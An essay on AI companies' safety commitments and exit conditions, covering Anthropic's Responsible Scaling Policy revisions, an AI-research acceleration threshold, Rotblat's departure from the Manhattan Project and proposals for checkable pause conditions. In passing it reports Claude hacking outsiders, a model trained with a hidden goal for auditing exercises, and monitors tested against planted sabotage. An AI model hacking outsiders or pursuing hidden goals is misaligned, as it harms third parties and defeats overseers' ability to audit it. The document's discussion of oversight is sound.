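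There is a respectable case for dropping the clause. Altman had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. He wasn't explaining why the clause was dropped, but anyone who accepts his argument should hesitate before helping a single project to win. However, that objection applied equally in 2018. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the trigger had been met, so nobody can show that OpenAI broke its promise.

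### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and the dangerous abilities that would require moving to the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment. But the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

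Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It then revised the policy several times. The changes, listed in its version log (Anthropic, 2026), were mostly small and often sensible. In October 2024 the company reported four failures to follow its own rules, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied the third level's safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against some sophisticated insiders. A critic could reasonably complain that Anthropic weakened the standard just before meeting it, although the company called the revision minor and disclosed it.

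The revision of February 24, 2026, was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while the others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

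In a post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial remained ambiguous too, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.
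- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It decided this would defeat the purpose, and it deserves some credit for changing the policy openly instead. It also had evidence that a firm requirement worked, because the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons.

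Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In October, Nathan Calvin included the revision in his list of complaints. He added that Anthropic had been the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which by his account places no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

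Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so it was entitled to change it. But many people trusted the 2023 version because it seemed binding, and anyone writing a promise to pause in 2023 could have foreseen the main reason for loosening it, which was that rivals might not pause. That reason is also the endgame argument. If it is always worse to let less careful companies lead, then it is still worse when a company reaches its own stopping point, so the argument that justified entering the race will also justify staying in it. Hirschman's trap, in which people stay because an organization is getting worse, works the same way.

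The new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they now depend heavily on what competitors do. The February version applies them to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to a written promise to use a lead for safety. If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

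Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that worries Anthropic's staff most. An April update clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can't infer from this when it will.

Some of Anthropic's intentions never became policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's 2023 essay recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay close to the lead but not take it, to avoid speeding up the race. Others who dealt with the company at the time remember no such limit. Because the limit was hearsay, nobody can hold Anthropic to it now that the company is often in first place.

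### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this version of the prospectus with two earlier ones. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened to it before. It based the November 10 statement on its overall pace and on the future models it expected, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

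Under the current policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it does not think it is close to. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

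The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a document reporting that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. That document assessed one model, while the announcement was a forecast for Anthropic's research as a whole, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Counting expectations makes the rule more cautious, because the work that speeds up progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows the effect, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some material in its assessment of the company's acceleration, including forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify the models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects and when.

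The measurements are also too imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below that figure, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Outside review can still be useful. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

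Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stop anything. The plans attached to it are to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding holes in its safeguards, and publish the results for outside review. Under the 2025 version, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. That threshold was different and applied to individual models, so the old rules might not have forced a pause this November, but they would at least have required Anthropic to explain why it wasn't pausing.

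Anthropic did hold itself back in some ways later that month. Besides postponing its next large training run, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). These steps support the claim that Anthropic will sometimes hold itself back when no rule forces it to. They don't show that the threshold works as an exit condition, because the policy didn't call for them.

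### What would make Anthropic stop?

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits the endgame argument, because if nobody can build advanced AI safely, a careful company is no better than a careless one and has no reason to compete.

The belief that AI can be built safely is so broad that hardly any evidence could refute it. It could be true even if Anthropic can't do it with its current methods in the next two years. If aligning superintelligence takes fifteen years of research, for example, the belief is true, but a company that builds superintelligence in three years could still kill everyone. The more useful question is whether Anthropic can make a particular system safe before training it.

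Repeated accidents might be evidence that competent operations and moderate caution can't reduce the risk enough. In his review of the essay, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe they can reduce it to an acceptable level. Someone who believes this can explain any single accident as an operational mistake. When Claude hacked outsiders, for instance, Anthropic first blamed a misconfigured test, then backed away from that explanation. For accidents to count against the belief, the company would have to commit beforehand to what it would conclude from them. It could announce that it had fixed the known faults, and that if the next model did the same thing anyway, it would blame its training methods.

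Failure to detect planted problems would be another kind of evidence. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Evaluators could repeat this with each new generation of models. If the teams did worse as the models became more capable, Anthropic would be losing the ability to tell whether its systems were safe, whatever its staff believed about the long run.

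A third possibility is to agree on a probability, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds and the "technical philosophy" post's author did when they settled on a 15% chance of needing a pause of ten years or more. By Bayes' rule, moving from Hatfield-Dodds's own estimate of 5% to 15% takes only one observation that is about 3.4 times as likely if the long pause is needed as if it isn't. For example, seeing a certain failure once would be enough if it had a 68% chance of happening when the pause is needed and a 20% chance when it isn't. The two of them could write down which failures they thought were that informative, because otherwise either could keep the same estimate whatever happened.

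Amodei changes his mind in response to events. In September, he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that companies also had to slow down. According to Ball, Amodei was persuaded by AI's growing role in building AI and by the attack on Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but Anthropic could adopt the new policy while remaining in the lead. If it concluded that it should stop, everyone involved would lose far more, including the people making that decision.

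Häggström thinks no further trigger is needed. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, and he objects that Amodei won't adopt a 60- to 90-day wait without guarantees from competitors. An advantage of his principle is that companies can't use competition as an excuse. But it assumes that the company's own conduct determines whether the world is destroyed, which defenders of the endgame argument deny.

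### Why Rotblat left the Manhattan Project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had an exit condition and acted on it. He was a Pole working in Britain when he began to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using one was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944.

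Rotblat soon had doubts. The Independent reports that he overheard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In an interview reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see that his presence was not really justified, but he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He stayed, unhappily, until he learned toward the end of 1944 that Germany had given up its project long before. He then resigned and went back to England.

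*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the Pugwash conferences, describes how security officers compiled a thick file that made Joseph Rotblat out to be a spy, and how his belongings vanished on the train journey when he left the Manhattan Project. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure couldn't persuade anyone else. It did not noticeably slow the project.

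Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In his 1985 article he gave the reasons he had heard from those who stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* adds that, having gone so far, the scientists were eager to see the result.

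Most of these people had joined for roughly the same reason as Rotblat, and when that reason disappeared, they found another one for staying. This is the strongest warning in the story for anyone who stays at a frontier company because of a particular rival. An employee who joined to keep OpenAI from winning might not leave if OpenAI became more careful, and might instead cite competition with China as a reason to stay.

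Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. It warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on people. Within days, a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American project, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused. The petition went through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until August 1. Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima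 on August 6.

The insiders failed to change the decision they cared about most. They had special knowledge and some access to officials, but they raised their objections when the bomb was nearly finished, through people who wanted to use it. They had more success after the war, when many of them helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. Rotblat had success from outside by helping to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Neither staying nor leaving stopped the bomb, but people who made either choice could still work on controlling it later.

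The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Rotblat had only one rival project to watch, Germany's, and it ended. AI companies have many rivals, and there is little chance that all of them will give up, so a researcher who waits for the competition to disappear may wait forever. A bomb also does nothing until someone decides to use it, whereas people like Evan Hubinger worry most about a danger that could come from building an AI system and losing control of it. Insiders may therefore have no separate decision about use to influence, which makes it more important to object early. Another difference favors staying, because safety researchers can make an AI system less dangerous, while few jobs at Los Alamos would have made the bomb safer for its targets.

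AI researchers also have more freedom to speak than Rotblat did. Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he was leaving, and Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. But many AI researchers own shares in the companies they work for, which gives them a financial reason to stay that the physicists at Los Alamos didn't have.

### How to write an exit condition

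Rotblat's condition worked because it concerned a fact he could not reinterpret, but he relied on other people to tell him whether it had been met. In 1942, Germany gave up any serious attempt to build a bomb, so his reason for working on one had disappeared before he reached Los Alamos. An exit condition therefore needs both a fact to check and a date on which someone has to check it.

It also needs a judge who does not lose money if the answer is to stop. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that others pose similar risks. That is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, and the trustees are not allowed to hold the company's shares directly. But outsiders can't see what the board and the trustees considered. Embedded evaluators would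 be a better choice if the company had to let them publish a plain yes or no, even when it redacted their reasons.

Tests of dangerous abilities are often ambiguous, so the condition should state what happens when the results don't settle whether a model is dangerous. A company will nearly always continue if it has to stop only when someone proves danger, but it will often have to wait if someone must first show adequate safety. Anthropic already follows the second, more cautious rule in part, since it applied its stricter biological safeguards without being certain that its models required them.

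The hardest part is keeping people from dropping the condition when it becomes hard to keep. A company could promise to announce any loosening a year before it takes effect. The company could then still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't quickly escape one in the middle of a race. It could also put the promise in a legally enforceable document. Under SB 53, California can seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for such laws, so a promise to pause would have more force there than in its voluntary policy.

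The conditions on the right of this table are invented, and someone who knew the work better might choose different numbers.

| Vague condition | A version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| A company will stop if AI can't be built safely | It will not start a larger training run after July 1, 2027, unless outside evaluators report that its monitors caught 95% of the sabotage they planted |
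| A company will use its lead for safety | If evaluators find it three months ahead of every rival, it will give half its research computing power to safety until the gap closes, and they will publish the share each month |
| A company will slow down if others do | It will adopt a 60-day wait within 30 days of two named rivals doing so, with the same evaluators checking all three |
| A researcher will leave if the company becomes reckless | The researcher will resign within 60 days if the company begins a training run over its evaluators' published objection |
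| A researcher will stay while the work is useful | On a fixed date each year, two friends outside the industry will read a list of what the work changed and vote on whether it was enough |

A company can optimize for any number used to judge it. For example, if it knows what kinds of sabotage its evaluators will plant, it can train its monitors to catch those while still missing others, so the evaluators should keep their tests secret and change them often. A rigid rule can also have side effects, as Anthropic's three-month testing interval did. These problems are reasons to choose conditions carefully and revise them slowly, but they are weaker reasons for having no conditions, because people deciding in the middle of a race will face the same uncertainty with more money at stake.

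The most important evidence may also be confidential, so it is better for employees to base their conditions for leaving on events that will become public, such as a broken commitment or the departure of evaluators, and to tell someone those conditions in advance. Joe Carlsmith came close to doing this when he wrote that losing the freedom to publish would be a strong reason to leave Anthropic, although he did not promise to leave.

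Anthropic has shown that it can keep promises with deadlines when it controls the work. In February it promised to build, by January 1, 2027, a system that finds holes in its biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the comparison and the deadline in advance.

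Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has said that the company could extend its training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders may be able to find out whether the training run starts on time. To judge whether it should have started, they would need to know what progress would have satisfied Anthropic, and the company's embedded evaluators would need permission to say whether it had made that progress.
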